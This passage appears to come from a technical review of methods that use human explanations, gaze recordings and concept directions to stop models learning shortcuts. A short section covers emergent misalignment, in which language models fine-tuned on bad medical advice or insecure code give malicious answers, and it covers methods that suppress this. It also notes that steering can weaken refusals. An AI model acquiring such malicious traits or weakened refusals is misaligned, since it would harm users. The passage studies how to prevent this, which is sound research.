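*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) automates some of this work. It uses an attribution procedure to find small image regions that change a classifier's decision, then builds new training images from them. It belongs with the altered-input methods, although the regions come from the model rather than from a person's judgement. This avoids the need for masks, but the procedure has less information about what should matter, because a region that changes the decision may be either a shortcut or part of the object.

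### Penalising a concept inside the model

Some shortcuts have no location that a person could mask. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, give the example of X-rays from one group all being slightly brighter. Masking the whole image would mark the bones as irrelevant too.

Their method represents the shortcut as a direction in the activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. People label which images contain the shortcut but do not need to mark where it is. The direction h runs from the average activations of images without the shortcut to the average of those with it. If a stands for the activations and f for the output, the penalty is

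(∇_a f · h)²

The penalty is the squared slope of the output along the shortcut's direction, h. It is similar to Ross and colleagues' penalty but is applied inside the network. Dreyer and colleagues freeze the earlier layers so that h keeps its meaning during training. They can also restrict the penalty to one class. For example, a network that had learned to associate shirt collars with hair that isn't blond could stop using collars for that label but still use them for others.

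The choice of direction matters because a penalty on a poorly aligned direction would leave much of the shortcut available. A common alternative to the difference between averages is the weights of a simple classifier trained to separate the two groups of images. To compare the two, the researchers added known shortcuts to images and measured how the activations moved. The difference between averages had an alignment of more than 0.9 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, while the classifier directions scored below 0.6.

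The method takes a trained network and trains it for ten more passes through the data. Like the retraining on sugar beet leaves, it can therefore correct a fault that has already appeared.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

A related problem arises when large language models are fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for instance, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The unwanted behaviour is a general trait, so it would be hard for annotators to mark it in the words of each example.

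Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe its main steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations differ from those of the original model.
2. Find the main directions in these differences, or separate the activations into features with another network.
3. Have a person or a language model read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
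4. Fine-tune the original model while removing those directions from its activations.
5. Stop removing them when training is finished.

Step 4 replaces the activations h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are the selected directions, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model has to learn the task without the removed component, and no training gradient passes through it.

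Ablation is stricter than a gradient penalty because it removes the component's effect for changes of any size, not just small ones. But the model can still learn the unwanted behaviour through directions that nobody selected for ablation. Ablation can also remove useful information if the task legitimately depends on the same concept.

Riché and colleagues tested concept ablation on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. In one case, the training examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was to teach the language without the recklessness. On average, concept ablation gave a worse balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than several competing methods. However, they obtained the directions from a separate set of weights trained on the unwanted trait alone, so the result does not directly test the original procedure.

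### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, one of the competing methods, does almost the opposite. It adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training on the examples shifts the weights less towards producing it.

Riché and colleagues apply the same idea with an inoculation adapter, a small set of additional weights. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it while a second set of weights learns the task, and finally discard the adapter. In one test, every training answer was in French encoded with a cipher. The resulting models could write French but had not reliably learned the cipher, even though this training included no unencoded French.

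The adapters gave the best observed trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was large. The version that suppressed unwanted traits most strongly also lost more of the wanted ones. The adapters require examples of the unwanted trait, whereas concept ablation requires someone to recognise the trait among the model's internal directions.

Such interventions may also have unintended effects on behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines whether preventative steering changes how models refuse unsafe requests. The concern comes from earlier studies in which steering a model during use weakened refusals even when it changed the trait as intended.

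### Can training find the concept without being told?

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that concept ablation requires someone to know the unwanted concept. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model once and finds the strongest pattern in the change to each selected weight matrix. Two vectors of length one, u and v, describe the pattern. It then discards the changes and trains again, replacing each gradient g with

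g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

If u and v are both (1, 0), this sets the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The original model's weights stay intact, so any useful knowledge along the pattern remains, but fine-tuning cannot add to it.

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment in a model trained on insecure computer code, and the model still achieved 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning produced. It cut misalignment from training on bad medical advice to about a fifth. When the training data was financial advice from a politically right-leaning source, GRASP reduced the model's political drift on other subjects by more than half.

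The method relies on the strong assumptions that the unwanted trait affects all the training examples in a similar way and affects the gradients much more than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that their theorem is correct not to identify a trait that isn't dominant in this sense. But the algorithm removes the strongest pattern anyway, and that pattern may then belong to the task. So they suggest inspecting the pattern and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

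*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses labelled examples during training to confine a concept to chosen internal dimensions, so that a developer can remove it afterwards. In one test, a small network compressed colours into four dimensions, and training kept vivid colours in two of them. Suppressing those two turned every colour grey but preserved its brightness. Before training, the developer has to know which concept to isolate, but can decide afterwards whether the model should use it.

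## Do eye movements and drawn attention maps say more than highlighted words?

Highlighting marks each word as either in the rationale or out of it, and people usually choose their highlights after deciding on a label. An eye tracker records where people look and for how long while they are reading, so it can capture differences of degree, as well as steps that a reader may not remember afterwards.

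### What an eye tracker records

During reading, the eyes alternate between fixations, which are brief pauses, and saccades, which are rapid jumps. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, list five common measures. Suppose someone reading the invented film review looks at *superb* for 200 milliseconds, jumps back to *cast* for 100, returns to *superb* for 150 and then moves on. Four of the measures for *superb* are:

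- First fixation duration: 200 milliseconds.
- Total reading time: 350 milliseconds.
- Go-past time, which includes the look back at *cast*: 450 milliseconds.
- Number of fixations: 2.

The fifth is the proportion of readers who looked at the word at all. For images, researchers usually turn fixations into a map by placing a blurred spot at each one and giving longer fixations more weight.

Readers also take in letters around the point they fixate, within a region called the perceptual span. In left-to-right reading, it extends about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right, according to research that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Someone who fixates the first letter of *superb* can therefore pick up something of the *is* before it and the *and the* after it, so a reading time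 of zero on those words doesn't prove that the reader missed them.

### Looking at something is not the same as using it

A long reading time can be misleading too. Readers tend to spend longer on long or uncommon words, so *Spielberg* might well have the longest reading time in the review. Training the model's attention to match reading times would then push the model towards the shortcut. The person who highlighted *witty*, *superb* and *moving* also read the director's name but judged it irrelevant. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty depends on that judgement, which the gaze record does not contain.

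Gaze avoids some of the distortions of marking by hand. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) point out in *VISER* that people who mark an image have to turn what they saw into deliberate movements, and tend to leave out some of what they explored. Eye tracking is noisier, because the eyes tremble and wander. Even so, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) cite a study in *ChartGaze* in which mouse-tracking data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15. Drawn maps can still show degrees of attention, because averaging several people's marks gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

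Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, found that the time readers spend on words correlates strongly with attention patterns in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. This doesn't show that people and models use the same evidence, because a word with a long reading time or a large attention weight may have little influence on the reader's decision or the model's output.

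### Three ways to use the signal

Researchers have put gaze and drawn maps to three different uses:

| Use | What the finished model receives | What training constrains |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss | The ordinary input | A map of where the model attends |
| As an extra input | The ordinary input and a set of gaze measures | Nothing about how the model uses the ordinary input |
| As a cue at inference | The ordinary input with a gaze position drawn on it | Nothing about how the model uses the rest of the input |

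Only the first use constrains how a model processes its ordinary input, and only to the extent that the attention map reflects what the model computes. The other two give the model more information, but it can still rely on the same shortcuts.

### Drawn maps in the loss

In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. They first showed pairs of faces to 363 people, who had to decide which face was real or which was fake and mark the regions that supported their answer. Their answers were right 69% of the time on average. In an earlier version of the experiment without marking, people did no better than chance. Asking people to mark regions may therefore have changed the decision itself, perhaps because they spent longer on each pair.

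The researchers kept only the marks from correct answers. They averaged them across people and blurred the result, which gave them human maps for 1,821 images. The loss for one image is

(1 − α)‖s_human − s_model‖² − α log p

where s_human is the human map, s_model is the network's own map and p is the probability it gives the correct class. They set α to 0.5, so the two terms have equal weight. The network's map is

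s_model = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

Each f is a coarse grid of numbers from the last convolutional layer, and each w is the weight of that grid in the score for the class. This class activation map requires no extra gradient computation, so it is practical to compute at every training step.

In networks of this kind, the class score is the average of the map plus a constant, so the unscaled map shows exactly how much each position contributes. But Boyd and colleagues scale the map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the human one. If scaling turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1, the two-position maps (0, 10) and (90, 100) both become (0, 1). The human term of the loss is then the same for both, although the first position contributes nothing in one case and 47% of the total in the other. Each position also combines information from a wide area of the image, so a high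 value over the nose may partly reflect the background.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained four network designs ten times each, with and without the human term, and changed nothing else. They tested the networks on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 faces from six generators, using the measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human maps improved the average score in 21 of the 24 combinations of network and generator. On faces from the ProGAN generator, DenseNet's score rose from 0.580 to 0.702, while Xception's fell from 0.740 to 0.725. On StarGANv2 faces, no network scored above 0.52 with or without guidance.

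Ordinary training on seven times as many images usually did worse than guided training on the original set. The four exceptions all involved faces from the generator StyleGAN2 or a close variant. This is unsurprising, because some of the training faces also came from StyleGAN2. Only five of the six test generators were unseen in training, although Boyd and colleagues describe all six as unseen.

In a follow-up, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether simpler maps would work as well as human ones. DenseNet's average score on the faces was 0.53 with ordinary training, 0.62 with automatic outlines of the face, 0.67 with automatic outlines of features such as the eyes and mouth, 0.71 with the human maps, and 0.75 with a plain blob in the centre of every image. Because the blob scored higher than the human maps, their advantage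 over the outlines may not show that people's marks contain something an outline does not.

### Gaze in the loss

The 2024 study also applied the loss to chest X-rays, using the gaze of five radiologists. An eye tracker had recorded them as they dictated their reports, so the guidance took no extra work. The networks had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. Across three network designs, scores rose from 0.73–0.74 to 0.75–0.76. The improvement is small, but ordinary training needed five to six times as many images to match it. Guidance from automatic outlines of the chest region produced less than half of the gain.

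Dowling and colleagues compared gaze and hand-drawn maps on the same task, detecting attempts to fool an iris scanner. These attacks included printed photographs, artificial eyes and patterned contact lenses. The researchers left one of seven attack types out of training, tested the network on that type, and repeated this for every type, with 12 training runs each. They measured the share of attacks that the network missed when its threshold rejected 1% of genuine eyes. The table gives estimates pooled over the seven types.

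| Source of guidance | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Eye tracking, four versions | 68–70% |
| Hand-drawn maps, three versions | 83–89% |
| Automatic outlines of the iris | 87% |
| No guidance, but features from large general-purpose vision models, nine versions | 77–95% |

The best version used only the gaze from each person's first impression and discarded stray fixations. It significantly reduced misses on four attack types and did not significantly increase them on the others. Misses fell from 55% to 19% for printouts and from 99% to 63% for artificial eyes, but rose from 23% to 39% for printed images of eyes with patterned lenses. The pooled estimates are very uncertain because the attack types differ so much. The best version's 95% interval, 42% to 93%, includes the unguided network's estimate of 79%.

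The researchers tested whether gaze maps help only because they are more spread out than hand-drawn ones. They blurred the drawn maps to match the spread of the gaze maps and then to exceed it, but neither version beat the unguided network. The comparison has other weaknesses. The gaze came from a mixture of experts and non-experts, whereas the drawings came from people with no training in the task. They were also asked to mark five regions, so they may have marked some that didn't matter or left out others that did.

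Despite this result, drawn maps can help with this task. In the 2024 study by Boyd and colleagues, maps from the same annotators raised DenseNet's score on iris attacks from 0.88 to 0.93. That study tuned the guidance to the network and the task, and its test did not hold out one attack type at a time.

Salamatian and colleagues put gaze into the loss of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They recorded 32 students answering yes-or-no questions about charts, which gave them 4,638 gaze maps. During fine-tuning, they added a term for the difference between the gaze map G and an attention map A, which they averaged over the model's early layers:

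(1/N) Σ (G_i − A_i)² / (1.1 − G_i)

N is the number of pixels. Because of the denominator, an error at the most-viewed point, where G is 1, counts 11 times as much as an equal error where nobody looked.

Accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points in three models compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest of these models gained 3.9 points when trained on only a quarter of the training data. A fourth model, ChartGemma, had already trained on more than 120,000 charts. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, even though the correlation between its attention and human gaze rose from 0.09 to 0.44.

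A model's attention can match human gaze more closely while its answers get worse. When the researchers doubled the width of the blur around each fixation, the correlation between the smallest model's attention and the gaze maps rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but the model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the 62.6% it reached without gaze. Wide, smooth maps are easier to match and contain less information about which part of the chart matters.

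Salamatian and colleagues also hid parts of the charts from the largest model. Masking the areas people had looked at lowered the gaze-trained version's score by 8.0 percentage points and the ordinary version's by 5.2. Masking everything else lowered the scores by 4.2 and 2.5 points, respectively. The researchers take the first result as evidence that the gaze-trained model relies more on the viewed areas. But in both versions, masking those areas lowered the score about twice as much as masking the rest, so the gaze-trained model may have learned to get more out of the whole chart without shifting its reliance towards the parts people viewed.

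### Reading times as an extra input

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used gaze to improve a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use such models as a substitute for human judgement when they train language models. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training minimises

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss contains no term for gaze.

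Nobody had recorded people reading these responses, so the researchers used two existing networks to predict reading measures from the text. A third, small network converted the measures into the format of the reward model's word representations. The researchers then either placed the result before the text or added it to each word's representation.

With one version of the language model Llama 3, accuracy on a collection of rated conversations rose from 65.9% to between 68.9% and 70.2%, depending on which measures were added and how. On a second collection, it rose from 54.7% to between 58.5% and 62.3%. The first test set had only 416 pairs of responses, so the gain there was 12 to 18 pairs.

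The other networks predicted the gaze from text that the reward model already has, so their predictions can't contain anything about how a particular person read a particular response. They can carry over general patterns from recordings of people reading other texts, and they may make useful features of the text easier for the reward model to find. Testing real gaze would require data from people reading such responses. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) studies eye tracking on language model responses.

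Lee and colleagues extended the method to reflect the perceptual span. Before giving the predicted reading times to the reward model, they spread each token's time over its neighbours. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The share that a token at distance d receives is proportional to

exp(−d²/2σ²)

In this formula σ is the width of the spread, and training sets one width for the left and another for the right. The shares from each token add up to one, so the total reading time stays the same. In one setting the learned widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, the next token on the right receives 96% as much reading time as the fixated token, and the next token on the left receives 46%.

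When the researchers placed the reading times before the text, spreading them raised accuracy from 68.38% to 74.73% in one setting. When they added the reading times to the word representations instead, spreading gained less than 2 percentage points. All the gaze data was synthetic. The baseline already used predicted reading times, and the study had no text-only baseline, so the gain doesn't show whether gaze improves on text alone.

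The resemblance to human vision also explains little of the improvement. With another version of Llama 3, accuracy was 69.23% without spreading, 74.19% with an equal spread on both sides and 74.81% with separate widths. The difference between the last two is much smaller than the variation between training runs. On a different set of responses, the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of the human pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading smooths out errors in the predicted reading times. This fits the results, which usually varied less between runs after spreading, and it would not require the model to read as people do.

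### Gaze as a cue for a robot

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) used gaze from people controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They drew a crosshair at each gaze position on the robot's camera images, then fine-tuned a model that converts images and an instruction into movements. When the robot works alone, a small separate network predicts where an operator would look, and the crosshair goes there.

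Across six tasks with 50 attempts each, average success rose from 26% without gaze to 56% with the crosshair. The gain was largest for placing a toilet roll on a spindle (18% to 72%) and negligible for folding a towel (42% to 44%).

The researchers removed the crosshair from a trained model's images in a bowl-stacking task to measure how much the cue itself contributed. Success fell from 72% to 58%, compared with 38% for a model trained without gaze. The fall is seven successes out of 50. If the crosshair had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.2 by an exact test. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because the model had trained only on images with a crosshair. Removing it made the input unfamiliar, as deleting words from a review does.

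Gaze recordings show what a person is about to do as well as what they find relevant now, so they contain information that a highlight of the relevant object would miss. In a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball, the operators' gaze settled near the place where they would meet the ball almost a second before their arms began to move. The ball arrived there about half a second after the movement began. The success rate was 12% with a crosshair on the ball's current position, about the same as with no cue, 38% with one at its calculated future position, and 52% with one at the predicted gaze position. When operators cleared a table, they typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it.

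Zhou and colleagues also added the same recorded gaze to the loss, so that training pulled the model's attention towards the gaze position and the finished model received no crosshair. Average success was 33%, 7 percentage points higher than without gaze. Success improved on four tasks but fell from 16% to 8% on table clearing and from 42% to 20% on towel folding. They took the strength of this guidance from an earlier method that used synthetic gaze, so a better setting might have helped, and each model came from a single training run. Still, in this comparison, the loss term was the only use of gaze that constrained how the model treated its ordinary input, and it was much less effective than showing the model the gaze position with a crosshair.

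## Do gains from guided training come from the human signal?

In the tests on computer-generated faces, a plain blob helped one network more than human maps did, so guided training can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to what people marked. To find out whether the human signal matters, researchers have to repeat the training with cues that contain no human knowledge.

Researchers have made this comparison most carefully in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Models can often answer without using the image. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of questions that begin "what sport". About 40% of them have the answer "tennis", so models learn to answer "tennis" whatever the picture shows. Researchers call this habit a language prior. The dataset VQA-CP exposes it because the common answers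 to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer might be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in the test.

### Two methods with large gains

Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, seemed to break this habit. Both start from a model called UpDn, which detects up to 36 objects in an image and represents each as a list of numbers. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to an object by summing the gradients of the answer's score with respect to that object's numbers.

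Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. The maps covered about 6% of the training data. An object's human importance is E_in/(E_in + E_out), where E_in is the average value of the map inside the object's box and E_out is the average outside it. Their method, HINT, adds a penalty for every pair of objects that the model ranks in a different order from people. Suppose the human importance is 0.9 for a racket and 0.2 for a fence, while the model's sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.4. The model ranks the fence above the racket, so the pair adds the difference between the two sensitivities, 0.3, to the loss.

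HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 percentage points, to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the gain to better visual grounding, meaning that the model relied more on the relevant parts of the image. Training the model's attention to match the same human attention maps did not reduce its reliance on language priors. They reasoned that later layers can ignore the image even when the attention is in the right place.

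Wu and Mooney noticed a further problem. Asked what a man was eating, a model connected the correct answer, "banana", to the banana in the picture but still answered "hot dog", which was much more common in training. Their method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), therefore has two penalties. Let S(a, v) be the sensitivity of answer a to object v, let a* be the correct answer, and let M be a set of up to six objects that the human cues suggest are important. The first penalty is

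min over v in M of Σ max(S(a*, u) − S(a*, v), 0)

where the sum runs over every object u outside M. It is zero if the correct answer is at least as sensitive to one of the marked objects as to every unmarked one. Call the object that gives the minimum v*. The other penalty covers up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one:

Σ w(a) [S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*)]

The weight w(a) is small when a wrong answer means nearly the same as the correct one, as with "cattle" and "cow". In the example, this penalty makes "hot dog" less sensitive to the banana.

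SCR reached 49.5% with cues from written human explanations and 49.1% with the attention maps. It reached 48.5% using only the objects named in the question and answer, with no human explanations. The small difference might have been a sign that the human cues contributed little.

### The same gains from the wrong cues

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately bad cues. They made inverted cues by replacing each importance score s with 1 − s, so the least relevant objects got the highest scores. They made random cues by drawing each score from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, and its last row shows a method that uses no cues.

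| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 73.9% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 71.2% |
| HINT, random cues | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
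| SCR, inverted cues | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| SCR, random cues | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Penalty without cues | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 78.0% |

The wrong cues worked as well as the human ones. Drawing new random cues on every pass through the data made no difference either, so the cues did not need to point to the same objects each time. Differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant. This does not prove that the versions are equal, but their overall scores differ by at most 0.2 points.

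The human cues had some effect on the models' sensitivities. The rank correlation between sensitivity and human importance was 0.10 for HINT with human cues, 0.05 with random cues and 0.01 for ordinary training. But even with human cues, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were most sensitive to one of the three most relevant regions.

### Forgetting that the answer is usually "no"

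Shrestha and colleagues argue that both methods work by disrupting what the model has learned about which answers are common. Almost all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test. For example, if "no" is correct for 70% of training questions and 30% of test questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test, while one that guesses at random scores 50%. Switching from always answering "no" to guessing would therefore add 20 points without any use of the image.

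To test this account, they designed a penalty that contains no information about images. If B is the ordinary loss for scores between 0 and 1, p the model's scores for all possible answers and y the correct scores, the new loss is

B(p, y) + λB(p, 0)

The added term pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%.

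The formula helps explain why this weakens a prior. The downward push on an answer is proportional to its current score, so it is stronger for an answer at 0.7 than for one at 0.3. However, a model that minimised the whole loss exactly would divide every score by 1 + λ, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping training before it converges. The reported result is from the eighth pass through the data.

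Two other results support this account. All the methods lowered accuracy on the training questions, by 6 to 14 points. They also lowered it on the ordinary version of the dataset, where the same answers are common in training and test. Accuracy there fell from 64.4% to 61.3% for both HINT and SCR with human cues. If the models had learned to use the image better, they should have improved on both kinds of test.

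Human cues may have had one benefit that is hidden in the overall scores. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. The random version made up for this by doing better on yes/no questions. Shrestha and colleagues did not test the difference separately, and the human version was less than a point above ordinary training. Still, the test is a poor way to detect a modest effect of the cues, because so much depends on reversing one prior.

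### A method that needs correct cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, accepted the criticism of earlier methods but not the conclusion that cues are useless. Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to the ordinary classification loss. Suppose the question is about the colour of a cube in a scene that also contains a sphere and a cylinder, and the cue marks the cube as important:

- Sufficiency: the model should give the right answer when it receives only the cube. The loss is the usual classification loss on this reduced image.
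- Uncertainty: when the model receives only the sphere and the cylinder, it should spread its probability evenly over all the answers. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a uniform distribution and the model's output.
- Invariance: the attribution scores of the sphere and the cylinder should be zero. The loss is the sum of their absolute values, after all the scores have been scaled to a standard length.
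- Alignment: the attribution scores should be proportional to the importance scores in the cue. Training increases the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they are exactly proportional.

The method removes an object by replacing each number in the object's representation with −1. Its attribution scores are plain gradients, which worked better in VisFIS than the two alternatives the researchers compared at that stage.

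Sufficiency and uncertainty are altered-input methods, while invariance and alignment are forms of explanation regularisation.

The researchers tested VisFIS on three question datasets, each with different common answers in training and in the out-of-distribution test. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA has photographs with questions generated from lists of the objects in them. VQA-HAT uses the maps people made by sharpening blurred images. The researchers excluded its yes/no and number questions from the main test. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for the UpDn model.

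| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random objects hidden, no cues | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS, correct cues | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

HINT and SCR helped little or not at all here, which fits the criticism of them. VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets with correct cues and reduced it with random ones. It also raised in-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 71.37% to 72.82%, so it did not work by reducing accuracy on familiar questions.

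The 10.5-point gap between correct and random cues on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of correct cues, because random cues can do active harm. Each training image kept the same random cue throughout, so the sufficiency objective repeatedly trained the model to answer from an arbitrary set of objects, which might not include the cube. When Ying and colleagues used random cues for only one objective at a time, accuracy fell to 36.70% for sufficiency, 39.58% for alignment and 41.87% for uncertainty. For invariance it was 44.20%, slightly higher than with correct cues.

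A fairer comparison is with the model trained with a new random selection of objects hidden each time. This training also teaches a model to cope with missing objects, but it needs no cues. VisFIS was 4.7 points better than that model on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 points better on GQA and 1.9 points better on VQA-HAT, so correct cues did help. But only the smallest gain, on VQA-HAT, came from recordings of what people looked at. The CLEVR-XAI cues came from the program that generated the scenes, and the GQA cues came from the programs behind the questions and from annotated objects, so the two larger gains show what nearly perfect cues can do.

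### When plausibility goes with accuracy

Ying and colleagues also found only a weak correlation across models between the plausibility of a model's explanations and its accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). This suggests that any benefit from correct cues doesn't come simply from making explanations more plausible.

They then grouped about four million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the explanations were, using deletion tests. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This pattern would be expected if models are right more often when they use the right evidence. But it is only a correlation, and an easy question could make both a correct answer and a plausible explanation more likely.

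The study also tested three measures intended to show whether a model is "right for the right reasons": its accuracy when given only the important objects, the stability of its answer when the unimportant objects changed, and its confidence when given only unimportant objects. If these measured good reasoning, they should help predict which models would perform well on unfamiliar data.

Across 100 models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the three measures did not improve predictions of out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and a prediction that also used the three measures had a correlation of 0.852. The best of the three measures alone had a correlation of only 0.333.

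One reason may be that training can change these measures without much effect on ordinary use. Training with only the uncertainty objective cut accuracy on the important objects from 49% to 11%, yet out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 36.8% to 38.3%. Hiding random objects, without any cues, raised accuracy on the important objects to 74%. A good score on a right-reason measure is therefore weak evidence that guidance has made a model more reliable on new data.

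### Cues that point to missing evidence

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that guidance has little chance to work in the usual experiments because the models receive the output of an object detector, which makes mistakes. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a cue that marks the right part of the image guides the model toward the wrong animal.

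In the GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution test questions came with all the relevant visual information. Matching cues to detected objects by location alone added more error, because it also marked objects that overlapped the relevant ones. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the objects' names and attributes also had to match.

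To correct this, Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's usual output with word representations of each object's name and attributes, plus its position. This let them find wrong or missing objects and fix them in the training data. They left the test data unchanged but added a separate score for the questions whose evidence was complete. The table shows the change in out-of-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on the same inputs without guidance.

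| Method | Usual training, all test questions | Corrected training, cues matched by location, complete questions | Corrected training, cues matched by content, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention supervision | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

The objection is partly right. Every method did better under the corrected conditions, including attention supervision, which earlier studies had dismissed. The last two columns use the same inputs and differ only in cue quality, so they are evidence that accurate cues matter, at least for VisFIS and attention supervision.

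For HINT and SCR, the differences between those columns are only 0.7 and 0.4 points. The study did not test random cues, so it cannot show whether their remaining gains come from the cause that Shrestha and colleagues identified. Under the corrected conditions, LXMERT, a more powerful model, gained 2.8 points with VisFIS, barely changed with SCR and lost 2.2 points with HINT.

The correction brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. The largest gain on complete out-of-distribution questions was 0.3 points, well below the variation between training runs. VisFIS had almost no effect there, although it had earlier produced a gain on the same dataset. Reich and Schultz point out that the annotations for these images cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 for GQA, and include no attributes such as colour. The questions also depend more on common sense, which makes the relevant objects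 harder to identify. These differences may explain the result, but the evidence for guidance is still weakest where the cues come directly from people.

### Highlights in text

The results for text are also mixed. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, first asked whether human highlights contain information that a model could use. In one example, a girl, Susan, calls all five of her friends, and the question is how many people she called. A model that selected its own evidence did not select the relevant words and classified the answer "5" as wrong. Given only the human highlights, the same model classified it as correct.

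Across the whole MultiRC reading-comprehension dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with only the human highlights. Removing about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated this gain, while adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less.

The practical question is whether a model can learn from such highlights during training. The researchers used a select-then-predict model and trained the selector on human highlights. They then tried several changes:

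- Giving more weight to highlighted words that the selector missed.
- Selecting whole sentences.
- Marking words as important or unimportant without hiding any of them.
- Ignoring human highlights that did not lead the model to the right answer.

The table shows test accuracy on MultiRC, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
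|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the full text | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Selector trained without human highlights | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Selector trained on human highlights | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

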